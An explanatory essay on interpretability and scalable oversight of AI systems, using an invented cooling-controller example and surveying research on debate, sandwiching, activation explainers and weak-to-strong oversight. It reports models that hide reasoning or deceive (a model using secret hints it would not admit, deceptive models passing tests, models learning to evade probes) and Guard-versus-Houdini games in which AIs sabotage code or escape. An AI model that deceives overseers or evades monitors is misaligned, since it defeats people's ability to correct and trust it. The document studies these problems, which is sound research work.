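Suppose a company tests two learned controllers, A and B, on identical cooling plants. Over three months, each plant uses 900 megawatt-hours, much less than it would have used under the engineers' rules, and the recorded supply water temperature never exceeds 45 °F. Only controller B has a fault, and we can consider two versions of it.

In the first version, B saves energy by switching a chiller off and on 30 times a day, which will ruin the compressor in four years instead of 20. In the second, B relies on one water thermometer, while A compares three. The thermometers have agreed so far, so the two controllers have chosen the same settings. But if B's thermometer starts reading 3 °F too low, B will let the water reach 48 °F while the record still shows 45 °F.

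| What the company examines | If B wears out a chiller | If B trusts one thermometer |
|---|---|---|
| Results (energy bills and temperature records) | No sign until the compressor fails | No sign until the servers run hot |
| Outputs (the settings B chooses) | Frequent switching, which an engineer would recognise as harmful | No sign while the thermometers agree |
| Internals (what B's network computes) | Perhaps no feature for wear | Dependence on one thermometer |

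An engineer who reads the log can catch the switching without any interpretability. Looking inside the network would probably add little, because the controller was trained only to save energy. Nothing in that training rewarded representing compressor wear, so researchers would not find a feature for it.

The reliance on one thermometer is different, because the network contains information that three months of logs do not. Engineers could also discover it by running a copy of B and falsifying the readings from one thermometer at a time. That test is easy to run, but somebody has to suspect the thermometers first. Nobody had a reason to test KataGo on loops until an adversary exploited them.

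Scalable oversight, in its usual narrow sense, means judging what a system is doing now, such as the switching. Predicting whether the system would behave badly in situations that haven't arisen yet is a separate problem. Even a perfect judge would have found nothing wrong with B's settings while the thermometers agreed.

The interpretability researcher Sam Marks formalizes this problem using two classifiers that give the same answer, C₁(x) = C₂(x), for every input x in a certain set. One reaches its answers in the intended way, and the other will make mistakes when the inputs extend beyond that set. The task is to work out which is which from their activations, without any labelled examples on which they disagree.

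Marks and colleagues solved an easy case involving a single classifier, which they trained to identify people's professions from texts in which profession always went with gender, so that every nurse, for example, was a woman. On texts without this link, the classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and the profession only 62%. The team used sparse autoencoders to list the 67 features that contributed most to its answers, and 55 of them seemed to concern gender. When the team switched those off, accuracy on profession rose to 89%. Retraining the final layer raised it to 93%, the same as for a classifier trained on texts without the link. The team could find the fault without such texts, though it needed them to measure the improvement.

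Gender is a familiar concept and was obviously irrelevant to the task. Marks expected the same procedure to fail on a harder pair, in which one classifier predicts whether a statement is true and the other predicts whether clever people would believe it. The two disagree only on statements that people can't reliably check, which is where an overseer most needs to tell them apart. Someone who examined the classifiers' features might find one for "true" and another for "true according to experts", but both would be active on the same checkable examples, so those examples could not show which feature was which.

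### How much an overseer has to understand

Overseers don't always need to follow a system's whole strategy. To reject Controller B, the company only needs to learn that its settings depend on one thermometer, not why each setting saves power. A hospital might want to know whether a diagnostic network uses a patient's recorded race, and a developer might want to know whether a model intends to mislead its users. Each of these questions is about one familiar thing. If a model's answers to factual questions depended on a feature that represents how knowledgeable the questioner is, that would be a warning sign whatever else the model was doing.

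Shah and colleagues consider how reliable interpretability has to be for different purposes. A method that is often wrong can still suggest hypotheses about a known failure or help people search for new ones. They cite an experiment in which highlighting influential words helped people find inputs that fooled a model in 35% less time. For routine monitoring, a probe that needs little compute can pick out suspicious cases for a slower, more careful check.

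A forbidden feature that affects a model's outputs is evidence of a problem even if we don't understand the rest of the model. Certifying that a model is safe is much harder, because failing to find such a feature is reassuring only if the search was thorough. One proposal is to list every feature in the model and inspect each for danger, but Shah and colleagues consider this extremely ambitious and probably unachievable with current techniques.

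Looking for a few familiar things, such as lying or manipulation, may fail because they may not take a familiar form inside the network. Shah and colleagues expect advanced chatbots to have many concepts for how their replies affect users and users' beliefs. Most of these concepts will be harmless or useful, since a good teacher needs them too, and it may be hard to pick out any that serve manipulation. A probe trained on lies that people recognise could also miss a way of misleading them that no person has tried.

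This is a more serious problem for intentions than for inputs. Researchers can test whether a network relies on a thermometer by changing the reading, however the network encodes it. They can't change an intention in the same way unless they have already found it. Models that learn from human text may well represent deceit much as people do, since so much text describes it. Most of the human concepts that McGrath and colleagues highlighted in AlphaZero also stayed readable as it became superhuman at chess. But a model that discovers through trial and error how to deceive might represent deceit differently.

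A monitor could instead flag any unusual pattern of internal activity. Shah and colleagues note that this is a rare use of interpretability that doesn't require anyone to understand the result. But a superhuman system will often do unusual things because they are better, so such a monitor might well have flagged AlphaGo's move 37.

### Checking a result without understanding it

For some tasks, overseers do not need the system's reasons. In 2026, AI systems produced proofs of major mathematical results that computers could check, including OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. A program checks that every step in such a proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Anyone who trusts the program can accept the theorem without following the proof or knowing anything about the networks that found it. They still have to understand the theorem's statement,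 because a valid proof of the wrong statement is no use to them.

Many tasks are easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Shah and colleagues point out that when a program can verify the desired behaviour, developers can use the result of that check directly as a training reward. They need elaborate oversight methods only where neither a program nor an unaided person can tell good outputs from bad ones.

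*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers how a person could accept a language model's answer without seeing how the model works. The person relies only on a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance were one in four and the checks were independent, a false claim would pass five checks in a row about once in a thousand attempts, since (1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024. But if the checks all had the same weakness, a false claim that exploited it could pass every one.

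Most of the superhuman tasks in earlier sections allow only partial checks. The final score shows that a Go program plays well, but not whether a particular move was good. An electricity meter measures the energy a cooling controller saves, but not the wear on the chillers. Molecular tests can confirm a fly neuron's transmitter, but only slowly. Software tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Checking works best when people can state everything they want from a result in a form that is easy to test. Mathematics comes close to this. The company with two controllers fell short because it did not think to include the life of its compressors in what it wanted.

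### Overseers with AI assistants

Hubinger thought that as models surpass human skill, their interpretability might keep rising, or at least level off, for an amplified overseer, a person who can judge more with the help of AI assistants than alone. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and in most related experiments people judge answers rather than explain networks.

In an early example, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman, Hyun and colleagues used a design called sandwiching, in which a model knows more about a task than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and researchers check those answers with the experts or against an existing answer key. This lets researchers study oversight of a more capable system while somebody still knows the right answers.

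Participants answered 100 exam questions on specialised subjects, or 100 questions about short stories they did not have time to read. They could ask an unreliable language model anything they liked. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they had without it. The results come from only four people on each task, because the design requires participants who know less than the model and the team left out a fifth person in each group who had outperformed it unaided. The study shows that people can get useful help from an assistant they can't fully trust, but experts or patient readers could answer these questions.

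Debate is a more structured form of assistance, in which two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a person decides which to believe. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Few people could check all of it, but if one copy points to a flaw in a particular clause, a person can read that clause. If each claim in an argument rested on ten smaller claims, and each of those on ten more, down through five levels, there would be 100,000 claims at the bottom. The debaters could lead the person to the one they disputed in five steps.

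Debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. That may not hold if a false argument has so many parts that neither debater knows which one is wrong. Researchers have not solved this problem. Experimental results are also mixed. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that when the debaters had no information the judge lacked, debate was not significantly better than asking the weaker judge model directly. Other studies found that debate helped when the judge could not see a text that the debaters had read. But hiding a text from a judge only partly imitates supervising a superhuman system, which might also reason better than the judge and be more persuasive.

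Outside these experiments, people usually hear from only one model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites studies in which a single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, and judges were less accurate than they were with a debate. When the adviser was a person, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

### Building large explanations from small parts

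Even with assistants, a person can consider only a limited amount at once. Christiano hoped to overcome this limit by building complex explanations out of parts that people can understand. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, he compares a neuron in a powerful network to a transistor in a computer. A transistor has no particular meaning because it takes part in many kinds of calculations, yet people understand computers by studying how the parts combine. Someone might likewise understand a neuron one small aspect at a time, in the context of the neurons around it.

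Whether this works for any structure, however complex, is an open question. Christiano connected it with factored cognition, the idea of solving hard problems by dividing them into pieces that people can handle separately. He saw some value even in failure, because research on factored cognition lacked good examples of important things that machines understood and people did not. If interpretability failed because a structure was too complex for this approach, that structure would be such an example.

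Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition is a small success of this kind, since every step uses school trigonometry. A chess position is already harder. Lin and colleagues traced several understandable influences on one of Leela's moves, but nobody has combined such findings into an account of how it plays. Explanations with many parts could also have the same problem as debate, because every part might look reasonable while one was wrong and nobody knew which.

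### Models trained to explain other models

If an explanation has too many parts for people to assemble, a machine could do more of the assembling. Jacob Steinhardt, a co-founder of the research organisation Transluce, argues that overseers need specialised assistants that are superhuman at oversight but not at everything else. He thinks these are feasible because faults in AI systems are usually hard to find but fairly easy to confirm, so developers can train the assistants on huge numbers of examples with automatic scoring.

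One such assistant describes what activates a neuron and trains on the descriptions that best help a scoring model predict the neuron's activity. An assistant based on an 8-billion-weight version of Llama outperformed GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model. However, the assistant may learn to write descriptions that are more useful to the scoring model than to people. A more basic difficulty is that some faults, such as those in code that can fool expert programmers, are hard to confirm even after someone points them out. Such faults are likely to be more common on tasks where AI outperforms people.

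Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained an explainer to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. An encoder reduces the activations at each token to 16 concepts from a list of 32,768. A decoder, based on the same model it is explaining, receives only those concepts and a question, such as whether the model represents the user as a woman. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, its concepts must be useful for answering many different questions. The system first learns to use the concepts to predict how web pages continue. The decoder then trains on questions about how the model represents its users.

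With enough training, this explainer answered questions about users' age and gender roughly as well as a similar system that could read all the activations. Its concepts became easier to describe with more data, though the improvement levelled off beyond about 100 million tokens. In case studies, the explainer revealed that the model had used secret hints it would not admit to using. When the model refused harmful requests, it typically said it was protecting users, but the explainer attributed the refusals to legal liability. Concepts related to liability were active, but that alone does not prove they caused the refusals.

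The concepts are not always easy for a person to use. In one example, the model had evidence that the user was a man, and two of the relevant concepts were described only by the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A decoder could infer from them that the user was male, but a person looking for a concept of gender might have ignored them.

Other explainers answer in ordinary sentences. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. In tests, these oracles found hidden properties of models at least as well as the best earlier interpretability methods. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. The oracle may then fail to report information that the activations contain, so an overseer could be wrongly reassured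 when it doesn't mention a concept.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need questions with known answers. One model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards more accurate reconstructions. In an automated test, AI agents used these descriptions to investigate a deliberately misaligned model and did better than agents using other methods. However, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the descriptions sometimes make false claims about the text the model has read, and that further training does not make this less common.

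All of these explainers can learn from automatic scores, so researchers can train them even on superhuman tasks where no person could supply the right explanation. But a high score shows only that the explanation gives another model useful information. An explainer that described a machine concept with the nearest human word could predict accurately and still mislead its reader.

### Systems that teach their users

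In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that a model should help people catch up with it. The model would track what a person knows during a conversation and use this to choose what to explain next. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought people learn most from tasks slightly too hard to do alone but manageable with guidance. For example, a version of AlphaZero that could talk might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play, then design suitable puzzles and answer questions about them.

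This proposal has only hypothetical examples and has not been tested. The grandmasters improved after studying AlphaZero's moves, which is some evidence that it could work for experts with time to study. Claude's mistaken account of how it adds shows that a fluent explanation may not match what the model does, even when there is no apparent incentive to mislead.

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour, so they think examining a network's internals may be better for high-stakes safety work. Their approach would also be hard to evaluate, because people learn differently and each person's replies shape the explanation. Kim and colleagues suggest making deception harder by questioning a model while changing its activations. The model would then have to keep its answers consistent with the effects of changes it did not choose.

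According to Hubinger, Olah has considered using networks as "microscopes", which make predictions but take no actions. People would inspect what a network had learned about the world and act on it themselves. They would be safer from a system's bad decisions but would depend entirely on being able to read its concepts. An overseer can reject a controller after finding one forbidden input, but someone using a microscope gains nothing from concepts they can't read. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with systems that act.

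### Oversight by weaker systems

Another approach is to have a trusted AI supervise a slightly more capable one, which then supervises the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often this would work. They had language models play games in which a Guard tries to detect or stop a Houdini, which tries to get past it. They gave each model Elo ratings for both roles. If E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

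p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and a 9% chance when it is rated 400 points lower. The team then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, taken from a website where users vote for the better of two answers. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a system is capable enough to play, rises steadily with general ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

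Adding intermediate overseers makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. In an invented example, a game favours Guards by 300 points when both sides have equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. A Guard facing a Houdini with 400 points more general ability is then 100 points behind in the game and wins 36% of the time. One intermediate overseer splits the gap into two steps of 200 points. The Guard in each step is then 100 points ahead and wins 64% of the time, so both succeed 41% of the time. With four equal steps, each Guard wins 76% of the time, but all four succeed only 33% of the time.

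The table shows the estimated success rates for the best number of steps when the final system has 400 points more general ability than the first overseer.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Help the other villagers identify a hidden killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage in a program | 10.0% |
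| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

In general, success became less likely as the gap grew. Debate's 51.7% success rate is much higher than the other games' rates but barely better than guessing, since a judge who chose at random would be right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in the main debate test, and stronger debaters gained no advantage over them.

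In Backdoor Code, stronger Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked. Among the backdoors that worked, those written by stronger models were no harder to detect.

The estimates are rough because Engels and colleagues measured single steps and calculated the rest by assuming that the trends continue. The models were also playing roles in simplified games, and none of the Guards could examine a Houdini's activations. The study therefore gives some idea of how hard oversight could be without interpretability, but not of how much interpretability would help.

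These scalable oversight protocols have had little use outside research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### Whether interpretability can be reliable enough

In 2025 Neel Nanda argued against his earlier belief that interpretability was a realistic way, and perhaps the only one, to make very powerful systems highly reliable. Supporters of that view point out that a deceptive model could behave perfectly in tests while its internal activity revealed the deception. Nanda replied that they were holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability could not meet either. Current tools make errors, networks store overlapping features, and it is extremely hard to prove that a model contains no mechanism for deception, because researchers who find none may have missed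 it.

One reader suggested getting around this by running only the part of a model that people understood, if they understood 99.9% of it, and leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. This resembles Christiano's standard of replacing a component without losing performance. Nanda thought it might work in principle with a strict enough definition of understanding. But a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can carry information that nobody has noticed, such as in the exact strength of a feature. Many rules that each make sense could also combine to produce something unexpected.

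Another reader mentioned probes that had detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda said he would be shocked if probes could exceed 99% on new models in unfamiliar situations. Anyone supervising a superhuman system would have to use probes under those conditions.

Nanda still recommends interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards. If behavioural tests missed 10% of dangerous models and an inspection of internals missed 30%, using both would miss only 3%, provided their failures were independent. If the inspection missed every dangerous model that the tests missed, using both would still miss 10%. So the benefit of interpretability depends less on its accuracy than on whether it catches what other methods miss. Nanda was unsure how far his pessimism would apply if large numbers of capable AI systems did the research.

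Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argue that people want an account of an enormous model that is both detailed and short enough to grasp. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte. If a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, they argue, a far smaller model would presumably have been enough. A shorter explanation has to leave things out, often the unusual cases in which a system is most likely to fail. For example, an accurate summary of how KataGo normally judges groups would have missed its failure on loops.

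However, Olah never promised that an explanation would fit in a paragraph, and people can search and check code the size of the Linux kernel without holding it all in their heads. An overseer may also need to answer only one question, such as whether Controller B relies on a single thermometer, and that has a yes-or-no answer however large the network is. Such questions can address known concerns, but not the unusual cases nobody has thought to ask about.

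A large network also doesn't always need a long explanation. Modular multiplication turned out to have a simple one, and Goodfire's Alzheimer's model led researchers to a simple measurement. These cases show that some, but not necessarily all, of what a network has learned can be compressed.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to interpretability's record, including a case in which DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion weights did a particular task. Their explanation worked less well when the question format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which studies broad patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. It has helped researchers make models more honest and remove dangerous knowledge. But researchers using it typically start with a concept they can name, such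 as honesty, so it faces the same difficulty as probes when people lack the relevant concept.

Even a reliable tool could stop working if developers trained models to pass its checks. Christiano warned that a model under pressure not to show certain thoughts would learn to hide them. In the invented example, if a company penalised any controller that a probe caught relying on one thermometer, training could produce a controller that relied on it in a way the probe did not detect. Shah and colleagues see a similar conflict, because using interpretability tools to help judge a model's outputs during training can make the same tools untrustworthy for deciding later whether the model is safe.
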